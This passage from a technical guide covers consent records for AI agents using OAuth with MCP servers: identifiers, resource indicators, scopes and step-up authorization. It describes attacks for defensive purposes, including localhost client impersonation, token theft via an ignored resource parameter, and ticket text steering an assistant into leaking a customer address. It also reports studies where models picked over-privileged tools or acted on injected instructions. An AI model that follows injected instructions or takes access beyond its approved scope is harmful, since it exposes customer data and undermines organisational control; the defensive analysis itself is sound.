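MCP's description of the attack assumes dynamic registration, but the attack would also work with metadata documents if the proxy accepts them from any domain. The attacker can publish a file at `attacker.example` and use the file's address as the client ID. The proxy would still need to ask the employee to approve each new client.

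An approver can't see from outside whether a proxy does this, so they have to ask its operator. The record should also name the service behind the proxy and the fixed client ID the proxy uses with that service. If the employee withdraws access at the database company, every client they use through the proxy loses access.

### A client on localhost

Many agents, including coding assistants, run on the user's own computer. After sign-in, the browser has to pass the authorization code to a program on the same machine, so the redirect address is something like `http://localhost:3000/callback`. Every computer has its own `localhost`, and any program on that computer can listen there.

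A metadata document can't prove which program receives the code. Suppose an employee's laptop has a malicious utility that looks harmless. The utility opens a sign-in link with a well-known coding assistant's client ID and starts listening on a local port. The authorization server fetches the assistant's real metadata document, the employee sees the assistant's real name and approves, and the utility collects the code. Because the utility started the sign-in, it also holds the secret needed to exchange the code. It may not have to use the port in the document, because OAuth lets local programs pick a port at random.

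WorkOS describes the check on redirect addresses as the guardrail against impersonation. The check stops a phishing client that uses an address such as `https://attacker.example/callback`, because the real client's document won't list it. But the sample document in the same post lists only local addresses, and a phishing client can pass the check by using one of those.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* tells authorization servers to show the hostname of the redirect address, and recommends an extra warning when a client has only local redirect addresses. This alerts the user to the risk, but they still can't tell whether the request is genuine, because a fake request would also show `localhost`.

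Phones can provide stronger evidence because the operating system can attest to an app's identity to the publisher's server, which then signs the app's requests. Parecki notes that desktop systems currently have no equivalent. A publisher could instead sign requests after its normal login, but Carleton and Parecki warn that an attacker might relay requests to that signing service. They left full mitigation out of scope and noted that dynamic registration has the same weakness.

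The attack requires a malicious program on the user's machine, which makes it harder than ordinary phishing. A record for a local client should state that its redirect addresses are local, and the approver may reasonably limit the approval to computers where the company controls what people install. The support assistant avoids the problem because it runs on the vendor's servers and its redirect address is on the vendor's domain.

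### A server on the user's machine

A local MCP server has no web address or issuer to record. The nearest thing to an identity is the exact command that starts it, including every argument. These two commands could come from the same set of instructions:

```
npx -y @tickets/mcp-server@2.3.1 --read-only
npx -y @tickets/mcp-server
```

The first specifies one version of a package and starts it in read-only mode. The second can download the publisher's latest version and leaves out the read-only restriction. If an approval mentions only "the tickets server", nobody can tell which one the approver meant.

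A command can also do more than start the server. One of MCP's examples starts a package and then, on the same line, sends the user's private login key to an outside address. An application that offers one-click installation must show the whole command, because a shortened version could hide the harmful part. It must also warn that the command will run code on the user's system and wait for explicit approval.

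The same command can start different code if someone replaces the package it refers to, so the command alone doesn't establish which code ran. For a server with access to anything sensitive, the record should also include a hash of the installed package. Docker treats local servers as a separate type that administrators can block altogether. It counts a server as local even if the command starts it in a container, because the server still runs outside the gateway's sandbox.

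### One client ID, many agents

A client ID identifies an application. The vendor may run hundreds of copies of the support assistant for different customers, change the model behind it, and let each copy start helpers for smaller tasks. All the copies and helpers can share the client ID `https://assistant.example/client.json`. South calls a client ID uninformative as an agent's identity, and judges that even a metadata document identifies the application the person is using, such as Claude Desktop, rather than the agent running inside it.

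McGuinness illustrates the problem in a blog post about an invented breach. One copy of a vendor's planning agent uses a valid token to send 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The logs show the expected client, user and scope. But the vendor runs thousands of copies, and investigators can't tell which one made the call or whether another agent started it. They may have to shut down the client for every customer.

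Several proposals for what to add differ on where an agent's identity belongs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards for identifying running software. According to TechStackups' summary of the draft, the agent gets its own identity and uses it as the client ID, while the token names the user in a separate field. An IETF working group has since adopted this work.

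Under McGuinness's proposal, the client ID would still identify the application, and a separate token field for whoever is acting would identify the running copy. The application's publisher lists which services may vouch for its copies. One of these services checks a copy and signs a short-lived statement that names the copy and its client ID. The authorization server verifies the statement before issuing a token. Investigators could then cut off one copy and leave the rest running. As McGuinness says, the proposal wouldn't have prevented the breach. A token already issued could also remain valid until it expired.

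The main argument against a client ID for every copy of an agent is the number of registrations. A thousand agents that each start five helpers a day would produce about 1.8 million registrations a year, too many for anyone to review. The argument is weaker against separate IDs for a handful of long-lived agents.

A third proposal deals with consent itself. According to NHIMG, a group that covers machine identities, the client would name the agent in its authorization request so that the consent screen can show the name. When the client later requests a token, it would have to prove that the request comes from the same agent. This comes closest to what a consent record needs, because it links the agent the person approved to the one that gets access.

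Companies such as Microsoft and Okta already sell identity systems for agents, but South finds that these systems work together only to a limited degree. Until a common standard exists, a consent record has to use the client ID as its main identifier and describe in words what the agent does, which model it uses, and whether it can start other agents.

Agents with different purposes should have different client IDs where the vendor allows it. If the support assistant shared its ID with a sales agent from the same vendor, the authorization server could not use the client ID to admit one and refuse the other. With metadata documents, the vendor only has to publish a second file at another address to create a second ID. Separate IDs for individual sessions would add little, since the company approves all sessions on the same terms. For sessions, the approver should ask whether the vendor's logs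 can connect a request to the copy of the agent that made it.

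## Naming the exact resource

The client ID and the issuer identify who asks for a token and who issues it. The record also has to show where the token will work. "The ticket system" is too vague, because a company may run several services under one name, with one authorization server issuing tokens for all of them.

### The resource parameter

Scopes usually describe what a client wants to do and leave open where it will do it. Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, in *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, give `email` and `channels:read` as examples. Their standard, also known as RFC 8707, adds a `resource` parameter that holds the address of the server the client wants to reach. The support assistant would add this to its request, with the colon and slashes encoded:

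```
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.tickets.example%2Fsupport
```

The authorization server can then restrict the token to that address. In one common token format, it writes the intended recipient into a field called `aud`, short for "audience":

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.tickets.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.tickets.example/support",
  "scope": "tickets:read replies:draft"
}
```

A server that receives the token checks that `aud` identifies that server, and refuses the token if it doesn't. Without this check, a malicious calendar service could take the token the assistant sent it and use it to read tickets.

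RFC 8707 makes the `resource` parameter optional, but MCP requires clients to send it in both the authorization request and the token request, whether or not the authorization server supports it. The MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Zhou and colleagues date this audience check to the June 2025 revision, so servers built for an earlier revision may lack it.

A client can also ask for one token that works at several addresses, though Campbell and colleagues discourage this. Every scope in the request then applies at every address, and each server can use the token at the others. A record with a single resource value avoids both problems.

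### Writing the address

Model Context Protocol calls the server's address its canonical URI and gives these examples:

| Address | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://mcp.example.com` | Yes | Scheme and host are enough if they identify the server |
| `https://mcp.example.com/mcp` | Yes | A path is allowed |
| `https://mcp.example.com/server/mcp` | Yes | The path picks out one server among several |
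| `https://mcp.example.com:8443` | Yes | A port is allowed |
| `mcp.example.com` | No | The scheme, `https://`, is missing |
| `https://mcp.example.com#fragment` | No | It contains a fragment, the part after `#` |

A trailing slash in the server's address is valid, but MCP recommends leaving it out unless the service treats the addresses with and without it differently. Several of RFC 8707's own examples end in a slash, so developers may write the same address differently depending on which document they follow. The scheme and host should be in lower case, although software should accept capitals there.

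Clients should give the most specific address that covers the whole service, which is its base address. Campbell and colleagues give the example of a user directory with separate addresses for users, groups and schemas. The client should name the base address that all three share. The support assistant's record likewise needs one address for the ticket server, however many tools the server offers.

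The approver can usually copy the value from the `resource` entry in the public file that lists the ticket service's authorization servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) lets an operator publish this file for the server's own path or at the root of the host. If a file at the root gives the whole host as the resource, the approver has reason to ask what else runs there.

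### Three records and a second server

Suppose the ticket company has one MCP server on its host on 1 September. In October it adds a second, for payment disputes, at `https://mcp.tickets.example/billing`. The billing server trusts the same authorization server and reuses the scope `tickets:read`, because disputes are also tickets.

| Resource in the record | Does the approval cover billing? | What happens if the assistant's token reaches the billing server |
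|---|---|---|
| "The ticket system" | Nobody can tell | It depends on the address in the request, which the record doesn't fix |
| `https://mcp.tickets.example` | Apparently, since billing is on that host | It works if the billing server accepts tokens for the whole host |
| `https://mcp.tickets.example/support` | No | The billing server should return a 401 error |

The record with only the host was accurate in September, and RFC 8707 recommends the bare host when a service is the only one on it. In October the host began serving payment disputes too. Nobody edited the record, but it became too broad, and the employee who approved access to support tickets may now have approved access to payment disputes. The approver should therefore record the path whenever the service has one, even if nothing else runs on the host yet.

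Under the current rule, when a client follows the link in a 401 error, the resource value in the metadata file must be identical to the address the client called. *Update to OAuth 2.0 Protected Resource Metadata Resource Identifier Validation* (McGuinness and Parecki, 2026) proposes also allowing the value to be the beginning of that address, as long as the match ends at a slash. `/support` would then cover `/support/archive` but not `/support-admin` or `/billing`. If services adopt this rule, an approver would have to check what the operator might add below `/support` as well as beside it.

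### When the authorization server ignores the address

A token can cover more than the resource named in the consent record. RFC 8707 only recommends that the authorization server restrict the token to the requested resource, and allows it to use a more general address as the audience. In the example, the server could receive `/support` and write `https://mcp.tickets.example` into `aud`. If the billing server accepts that value, the assistant's token works there too.

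A client can't reliably tell which resource its access token is for. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026) explains that an authorization server may ignore the `resource` parameter, accept only some of the requested addresses, or substitute its own, and that the standard gives it no way to report which it did. Clients aren't supposed to read the token itself, and its audience may be an internal label that doesn't resemble an address.

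An attacker can exploit the gap. Adapted to the support assistant, the attack that McGuinness and colleagues describe works like this:

1. An attacker runs a translation server and publishes a file naming `https://login.tickets.example` as its authorization server.
2. The assistant follows the file and requests a token for the translation server, with the scope `tickets:read`.
3. The employee sees the familiar sign-in page and approves.
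4. The authorization server ignores the resource parameter and issues a token that the ticket server would accept.
5. The assistant sends the token to the translation server, and the attacker uses it to read tickets.

Checking the issuer wouldn't help, because the employee really did sign in at the ticket company's authorization server. An authorization server that honoured the parameter would stop the attack, either by refusing an address it doesn't know or by issuing a token that the ticket server rejects. McGuinness and colleagues propose that it also return the accepted resource with the token, so the client can compare that resource with the one it requested. Their proposal was still an individual draft in October 2026.

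Until something like it is common, the approver has to ask the operator what audience the tokens carry, or have someone send a token for `/support` to another server that trusts the same authorization server and see whether that server rejects it with a 401. Microsoft's *Insufficient Authentication & Authorization* recommends registering each MCP server separately in its identity system and checking that a token's audience matches the server receiving it. It suggests checking both at the gateway in front of the server and in the server's own code.

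### Token passthrough

The audience check also protects services behind the MCP server. Suppose the ticket server looks up delivery addresses in another company's customer database. A careless developer might have the assistant obtain a token for the database and send it to the ticket server, which forwards it without checking whom it was for. This is token passthrough, and Model Context Protocol forbids it for several reasons:

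- The assistant now holds a token that opens the database directly, so it can bypass any limits or checks that the ticket server applies.
- The ticket server may be unable to read the token, and then can't tell which client is calling. The database's logs may also attribute the request to the wrong source.
- Someone who steals a database token can use the ticket server as a relay for extracting data.
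- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can reach the rest.

The MCP documentation recommends separate tokens even for a server that only relays requests and seems to have nothing to protect. Such a server may need security controls later, and they are easier to add if the tokens were separate from the start.

The correct arrangement uses two tokens. The assistant's token works only at the ticket server. The Model Context Protocol specifies that the ticket server acts as a client of the database and uses a separate token issued by the database's own authorization server.

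Passthrough would make the record's resource field false, because the record would list `/support` while the assistant held a credential for the database. Using two separate tokens avoids this, but the assistant's token doesn't show what the ticket server can do at the database, where the server's own token might allow changes as well as lookups. The record should therefore state, next to the name of the service behind the server, that the server uses its own token there and what that token allows.

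The question will come up often. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues could fully test, 81 (68%) connected to an outside service through delegated authorization. The researchers chose servers that allowed dynamic registration, so the share may differ among other servers. The figure counts servers where passthrough could arise, whether or not they do it.

### Which data on the server

The resource value identifies a server, and a server can hold a great deal of data. `https://mcp.tickets.example/support` might contain separate queues for refunds, legal complaints and requests from the company's own staff. A mail server has one address for thousands of mailboxes. The record needs another field for the data the agent may reach:

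| Service | What the address leaves open | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Mailbox and folder | Mailbox `returns@shop.example`, folder "Inbox" |
| Files | Folder | `/contracts/2026`, read only |
| Tickets | Queue | "Refunds" and "Deliveries" |
| Customer database | Customer or region | Customers with an open ticket |

A tenant is one customer organization among many on a shared service, and the address can sometimes identify it. Campbell and colleagues recommend including the part of the address that does, so that a token for one company can't be used to access another company's data. If every tenant shares one address, the tenant belongs in the data field.

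### Rich Authorization Requests

OAuth can carry this kind of detail too. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds structured descriptions of the access a client wants. A request limited to the refunds queue might look like this:

```json
[{
  "type": "https://tickets.example/queue-access",
  "locations": ["https://mcp.tickets.example/support"],
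  "actions": ["read", "draft_reply"],
  "datatypes": ["messages"],
  "identifier": "refunds"
}]
```

Only `type` is required. The service defines each type and the meaning of its other fields. The server's address appears again under `locations` because the `resource` parameter doesn't affect how the authorization server processes these details.

One object grants every combination of the values it lists, which an approver who reads the lists separately could easily miss. If someone added `attachments` to `datatypes`, the assistant could read both messages and attachments and use both to draft replies. To let it read attachments but use only messages in drafts, the client has to send two objects.

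The user at the consent screen can also fill in a detail that the client doesn't know. In one of the standard's examples, a client asks to read a medical record without knowing its number. The user picks a patient, and the authorization server returns the token with the identifier `patient-541235`. The consent record for such a connection can specify beforehand that the user will choose one patient's record, and someone can add the identifier afterwards.

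An authorization server that supports the standard must refuse an unknown type or an object with unknown fields, and must return the granted details with the token. These rules make a misunderstanding much easier to notice than with the `resource` parameter. The authorization server must also pass the details to the server that holds the data, and that server must enforce them on each call.

Rich Authorization Requests take work from both the service and the client. The service has to define its types, explain them on the consent screen and build the checks. MCP's authorization page doesn't list Rich Authorization Requests among the standards it builds on, so an approver can't assume that an MCP client or server supports them. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) says that clients have no standard way to discover what a type should contain, so they depend on private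 arrangements. The draft proposes a published description of each type and an error for requests with too little detail.

### When the service can't enforce the limit

Many services offer only a scope such as `tickets:read`, which covers every queue. If the agent is meant to read only the refunds queue, that limit is still worth recording, but the entry must also show that the token gives access to every queue.

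The company may be able to enforce the limit through the account the assistant uses. If the employee who clicks "Allow" can see every queue, the assistant probably can too. The company could instead create an account that can open only the refunds queue and connect the assistant through it. This relies on permissions the ticket service already checks. *Overlaying Governance* similarly recommends reusing an organization's existing access rules for agents. The record should then name the account, because giving it access to another queue later would also widen the assistant's access.

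The program that hosts the agent may also be able to filter requests by queue. This is weaker than limiting the token itself, because the token still gives access to the other queues and anyone who steals it can bypass the filter.

If neither option is available, the entry could read: "Intended data: refunds queue. Enforced by: nobody. The token reaches all queues, including legal complaints." The approver should decide as if the agent will read every queue. A prompt instruction to stay within one queue doesn't change that, because text in a ticket can lead the model to ignore it.

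### Resources acquired while the agent works

An approver can look up a queue or a mailbox in advance, but some agents create or discover resources after approval. *Overlaying Governance* observes that an agent can find new tools and other agents as it runs, so nobody can set the system's boundaries at design time. Because listing every possible operation isn't feasible, the paper suggests limiting the range of resources, for instance by letting an agent edit proposals but not budgets.

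A range is less helpful when an approved call creates something with its own permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud machine. The payment, price and delivery all pass their checks, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which nobody approved.

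Spending limits don't replace naming the exact resource. An agent allowed one worker could enrol four free ones under different names, and a refund can return the money for a credential while leaving it active.

Zhu and Wang propose putting a broker between the agent and any resource it acquires. The broker quarantines the new resource and checks with the provider what the resource can do. It activates the resource only if those capabilities, combined with everything the agent already has, stay within the approved limits. This allows a rule such as "may read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both". The agent receives a reference to the resource, never the credential, and the broker checks each later use.

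In tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Another 18 cases connected MCP calls to Docker's software for running isolated programs. Both harmless cases completed, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorized request to start a program. The researchers defined these cases in advance, and the guarantees depend on every acquisition passing through the broker and on the provider giving accurate information. Some cloud platforms already offer part of the protection. Amazon's, for example, separates permission to start a machine from permission to give that machine a particular role.

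A consent record can include a rule for resources that don't exist yet and so can't be listed. For an agent that tests software, the entry might allow one machine at a time from a named provider, with a read-only role and no outside network access. It might also name whoever checks the role before the agent uses the machine.

The support assistant also needs a rule. Suppose the ticket server has an export tool that turns search results into a download link, which works for anyone who has it. The assistant could create the link with `tickets:read`, and the link would keep working without a token. An entry such as "New resources: none, including accounts, credentials and shared links" forbids this but doesn't block it. To enforce the entry, either the ticket server has to withhold the export tool from the assistant, or the program that hosts the assistant has to block calls to the tool.

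## Scopes and the reasons for them

The resource value sets where a token works, and the scopes set what the client can do there. The server's operator chooses the scope names, so `tickets:read` means little to an approver until someone looks up what it allows. Each scope in a consent record therefore needs a reason beside it, written by someone who has checked what the scope allows.

### What a useful reason contains

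A useful reason connects the agent's task to an operation on the server and that operation to the scope. It also explains why no narrower scope would do. For the support assistant, the entries could look like this:

| Scope | Weak reason | Useful reason |
|---|---|---|
| `tickets:read` | "The assistant works with tickets." | "To answer a delivery or refund question, the assistant must read the customer's messages. `tickets:list` is narrower but shows only subject lines." |
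| `replies:draft` | "Helps staff reply faster." | "Staff want a proposed answer waiting in the ticket. The `draft_reply` tool saves one and needs this scope. `replies:send` would also work, but it could send without a person." |
| `tickets:*` (refused) | "Avoids more prompts when we add features." | "Refused. The job only reads tickets, and `tickets:read` covers that. The wildcard also allows deleting and reassigning them." |

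A good reason for a scope is specific enough that a colleague could prove it wrong. For example, a colleague can check a claim about what `tickets:list` shows against the ticket service's documentation. The reason "the assistant works with tickets" doesn't rule anything out, because it is equally true of an assistant that deletes them.

The refusal belongs in the record too, because the vendor may ask again in October. A wildcard scope also covers whatever the operator later adds under the same prefix, so nobody can know in September what it will permit. Model Context Protocol lists wildcard scopes as a common mistake in scope design.

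Many apps request access that their descriptions don't explain. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, crawled more than 8,000 apps for Microsoft 365 and found both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. They sorted these apps into 24 topics and looked for apps whose permissions differed from those of similar apps. Three detection methods all flagged the same 139 apps (13%).

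Vacation Tracker, which manages time off, could edit the calendar of everyone in an organization and change users' mailbox settings, which the researchers considered hard to justify. The app may need the mailbox access to set automatic out-of-office replies, which Microsoft keeps among those settings, and one written sentence giving the reason would have settled the question. Mindomo, a mind-mapping app, has to save files, but its permission covered every file in the organization.

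Longo and colleagues stress that an unusual set of permissions doesn't imply bad intent, and they didn't observe what the apps did with their access. Their method also missed two notification apps that could read Teams conversations, because many other notification apps request the same access. The fact that similar products request a scope is therefore a poor reason to grant it.

### When no scope is the narrowest

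Sometimes either of two sets of scopes is enough for a task, but each allows something the other doesn't. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) generated tasks from the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish, and found this in 3.2% of the tasks built from Google's resources and 29.8% to 33.3% of those built from Microsoft's. The rates may be different for the tasks that working agents do.

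Two scopes, for example, are each enough to read project details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service:

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Operations it allows | 286 | 565 |
| Services it reaches | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something, by Xu's count | 144 | 61 |

Choosing between a scope that reaches more services and one that can change more means deciding which risk matters more. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. The decision can be recorded in one line, such as "Chose `cloud-platform.read-only` over `bigquery`: reaches more services but can change less."

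A vendor's risk rating may not distinguish broad permissions from narrow ones. In Microsoft's system, an app can list and create OAuth permission grants with either of two permissions. One opens 355 endpoints (addresses for individual operations) and the other opens 11, but Microsoft gives both the same privilege level. Scope names can also mislead. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues found in *MiniScope* (2025) that Google Calendar's scope for reading public events allows more methods than its scope for reading events in general.

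### How an MCP client chooses scopes

An MCP client doesn't normally see the consent record. On first connection, Model Context Protocol recommends that it choose scopes in this order:

1. It requests the scopes named in the server's 401 response, known as the challenge.
2. If the challenge names none, it requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's public metadata file.
3. If the server publishes no such list, it leaves the scope out of its request. Under OAuth, the authorization server then applies a default or refuses.

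The scopes in the server's challenge don't have to match the published list, and the client must treat the challenge as authoritative for that request. An approver who reads only the public file may record the wrong scopes. Sending the server a request without a token shows which scopes it requires.

Some clients also add `offline_access`, which requests a refresh token but doesn't give access to any data. MCP servers shouldn't list this scope, so an approver may first see it on the consent screen. One reason to request it might be that the agent has to work when nobody is signed in.

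The fallback to every listed scope is hard to reconcile with least privilege, the principle that a program should get only the access its job requires. If the ticket server's challenge named no scopes and its file listed `tickets:read`, `tickets:*`, `replies:draft`, `replies:send` and `customers:export`, the assistant would request all five. MCP's own security guidance describes an attacker stealing a token that has broad scopes because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all.

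According to the same guidance, the fallback exists because a general-purpose client may connect to thousands of services and usually lacks the information to judge their scopes. Model Context Protocol therefore leaves the choice to the authorization server and the user. The guidance also recommends that the published list contain only the scopes needed for basic use and that the client request more as it needs them.

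This defence works if operators keep their lists short and users can decline individual scopes, but MCP guarantees neither. Enough operators publish every scope that the guidance warns against it, and the authorization server can issue fewer scopes than the client requested but doesn't have to. The employee at the consent screen may have no more information about `customers:export` than the client has. An organization that has already recorded its reasons can do better by configuring the client to request only the recorded scopes, which MCP allows because its order for choosing scopes is a recommendation.

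### Step-up authorization

An agent may need more access after it starts work. When the ticket server refuses a request because the token lacks a scope, the assistant starts what MCP calls step-up authorization. It adds the scopes named in the 403 error to those it requested before, sends the user back to the authorization server with the combined set, and retries the original request with the new token.

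Over 90 days, the set could grow like this:

| Date | What the assistant was doing | Scope in the server's response | Scopes it then requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Connecting for the first time | `tickets:read`, `replies:draft` | 2 |
| 17 September | Looking for a late parcel | `orders:read` | 3 |
| 8 October | Checking a name that didn't match the order | `customers:read` | 4 |
| 12 November | Answering a refund request | `refunds:create` | 5 |

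Each added scope had a plausible reason at the time. By 12 November the assistant could both read customer details and pay out refunds, though nobody had decided that one program should do both. The step-up flow has no way to drop a scope after the job that needed it.

Clients keep their old scopes when they request new ones to avoid getting stuck in an endless loop. WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, a software company's account of implementing an earlier revision, describes this happening to clients that didn't accumulate scopes. Such a client would get a token for the new scope alone, fail at its next ordinary task, get a token for the old scope alone, and fail again. The July 2026 revision tells clients to keep earlier scopes. The Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long tasks that need additional privileges along the way.

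The set grows faster because the client carries forward the scopes it previously *requested*, so a scope that the authorization server didn't grant in September can reappear in October's request. It also grows faster when the MCP server names more scopes than the current operation needs. Model Context Protocol recommends including related scopes that commonly work together, to spare users repeated prompts, and permits adding any that the server expects the client to need soon.

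Xu offers some evidence that requesting scopes step by step does little harm within a single task. In 23,448 simulated workflows on Google services, a program that chose the narrowest sufficient option at each step ended with the smallest possible set of scopes for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. A program that always chose the widest option exceeded that set in only 5.5% of workflows. But each workflow had at most eight operations, all within one Google service. The support assistant's problem develops over months, because it keeps its September scopes while doing its November work.

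### The approved set as a ceiling

The scopes in the consent record should be the most the client can get without a new decision. A check against them is short:

```python
approved = {"tickets:read", "replies:draft"}
wanted = already_requested | newly_challenged
extra = wanted - approved
if extra:
    refuse_and_notify_owner(extra)
```

On 17 September, `extra` would contain `orders:read`. The assistant would leave the question about the late parcel to a colleague, and the owner would hear about the request. If parcel questions are common, the owner can propose the scope with a reason, and the approver can judge it alongside the two already there.

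The authorization server is the best place for this check because a compromised client could skip its own. If the server can't hold a list of permitted scopes for each client, the program that hosts the agent can run the check instead. Without either check, an employee can widen the grant by clicking "Allow" in the middle of a task they mostly want finished. Agents that get tokens with their own credentials may also attempt step-up. They have no user to ask, so the authorization server's list may be the only limit.

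The ceiling works only if the approved scopes are narrow. MCP servers must accept a broad scope wherever it implies a narrower one. If the record allowed `tickets:*`, the server would never challenge the assistant for anything under that prefix, so the check would not catch any of those requests.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes setting the maximum access for each role and using a classifier to narrow the agent's access further for each task. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it reasons. This approach would suit the assistant on days when it only answers delivery questions, though the classifier could misjudge a task.

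### Letting software choose the scopes

Software can also work out the smallest set before anyone approves it. MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, sits between an agent and the services it uses. The agent submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call and gives every scope a cost, equal to the number of methods it opens. It then solves this problem:

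```
minimize    the total cost of the selected scopes
subject to  every call in the plan has at least one
            selected scope that allows it
```

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can open more methods than necessary. Suppose one scope opens three methods and covers the first call, another opens three different methods and covers the second, and a third opens five and covers both. Choosing call by call opens six methods, while the solver finds the option that opens five. This situation is common, since 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be authorized by more than one route through the scope hierarchy.

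MiniScope prompts the user if the plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted. It also keeps the real credentials away from the agent and blocks calls outside the granted scopes. In tests on ten real applications with invented requests, it added 1% to 6% to the running time.

The researchers also asked language models to choose the scopes from the same information. The three proprietary models matched the solver 70% to 83% of the time, and the two open ones 20% to 34%. All five date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 models that Xu tested were much better at avoiding plainly excessive access. When offered both minimal and larger sets, six models chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, they passed over an option that was at least as good as their choice on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one.

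Zhu and colleagues then applied the solver to connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025 and found six with more access than their tools needed:

| Connector | Methods its permissions opened | Methods under the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
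| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's interface described its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions allowed changing and deleting emails and events. These connectors may have changed since. An approver can manually check any agent for excess permissions by listing its tools and identifying any requested scopes that none of them require.

An agent given more access than it needs may well use the excess. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with six tools. All six tools could do the job, but three carried more privilege than necessary. Six of the models used one of those three in more than 30% of tasks.

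Temporary faults such as connection errors made this worse, even though extra privilege does nothing to fix them. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one lower-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Newer models may behave better, but the result is a good reason not to let the agent's model decide when to request a wider scope.

### A scope that changes its meaning

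A service can change what a scope permits without changing its name, as in the earlier example where `tickets:read` came to include attachments. The ceiling doesn't catch this because the scope's text stays the same. A hash of the tool definitions may also miss it, because a server can keep the mapping from scopes to operations elsewhere.

Model Context Protocol counts silent changes of this kind as a mistake and expects operators to version their scopes. In case an operator doesn't, the record should include a dated list of what each scope allowed at approval:

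```
tickets:read, as of 1 September 2026
  get_ticket      subject, messages, status
  search_tickets  subject, status
  export_tickets  download link to search results
```

The owner can compare the list with the current documentation, or test the scope with an account that has no other scopes. Either check takes some effort and will miss changes made between checks.

### One scope for harmless and harmful tools

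The list above also shows that `tickets:read` covers `export_tickets`, the export tool from the earlier example. The assistant needs only `get_ticket`, not `export_tickets`, but no scope grants the first without the second.

MiniScope wouldn't help here, because it doesn't protect against a misled agent that makes a different call within the same scope. Ideally the operator would split the scope. A server can also apply its own rules to each call, and the Model Context Protocol warns operators against relying on a token's scopes alone. If the operator does neither, the company can block the tool in the program that hosts the agent, or require a person's approval to use it.

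The approver should judge the scope by the most harmful tool it opens that nothing blocks. The recorded reason for `tickets:read` would end with "This scope also opens `export_tickets`, which the job doesn't need. The assistant's host program blocks that tool."

### Two harmless scopes that leak data together

Suppose the company also gives the assistant the scope `status:post` so that it can announce delivery delays on the public status page. Neither reading tickets nor posting delay notices discloses private information outside the company on its own, but with both scopes, an instruction hidden in a ticket could get the assistant to publish a customer's address.

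Each consent record covers one server, so two people could each approve a connection correctly and still create this problem. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a document doesn't include permission to pass it on. But neither server can tell where the text came from. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) extends the concern to several agents, whose separate permissions may combine across an organization, and proposes looking for such combinations during design.

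One remedy is to write forbidden combinations of actions into the scope. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope as four sets: permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data, and combinations of actions that the agent must not perform. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent gets only the permissions found in both scopes and must follow the prohibitions in either. If the first agent were banned from reading tickets and then posting publicly, the second would be too.

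The protection depends on how finely someone sorts tools into types of action. If posting a delay notice and saving a draft both count as "write", the rule either blocks the assistant's normal work or allows both actions.

OAuth scopes have no field for combinations the company forbids, so the approver should search for other records with the same client ID before signing and note any forbidden combination. For the assistant, the simplest fix is to give status page access to a separate agent that has its own client ID and can't read tickets.

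### Whether scopes suit agents at all

Some researchers think better scopes can't solve the underlying problem. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to "transfer $100 to Bob". A bank that uses scopes can ask the user only whether the agent may make transfers. If they agree, the agent can send any amount to anyone.

They argue that smaller scopes don't fix this, because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient, and some values don't exist until the agent is at work. For example, no scope written in advance can express "a quarter of my Citi balance". Rich Authorization Requests can carry an exact amount, but the user would then have to approve every call.

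Their alternative, PAuth, takes the task itself as the authorization. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance to Citi from a Chase account:

1. Each bank receives the task and uses a language model to translate it into the calls it should expect. Chase expects one transfer to Citi, for the balance divided by four.
2. Citi reports a balance of $400 and signs it, so the agent can't alter the figure.
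3. Chase accepts a transfer of exactly $100 to Citi. For $101, or for any other recipient, it asks the user.

In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. Ordinary scopes would have allowed every adversarial call that kept the right tool but changed its values.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested how much a token's scope limits the harm an agent can do. The experiment exposed five small language models to malicious instructions in 128 scenarios, recorded the action each model chose, and submitted the same action under different credentials. Harmful actions went through in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with a broad token, depending on the model, and in none with a token limited to the task's actions and resources. Adding a separate policy engine produced no measurable further reduction in harm because the limited token had already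 blocked every harmful action.

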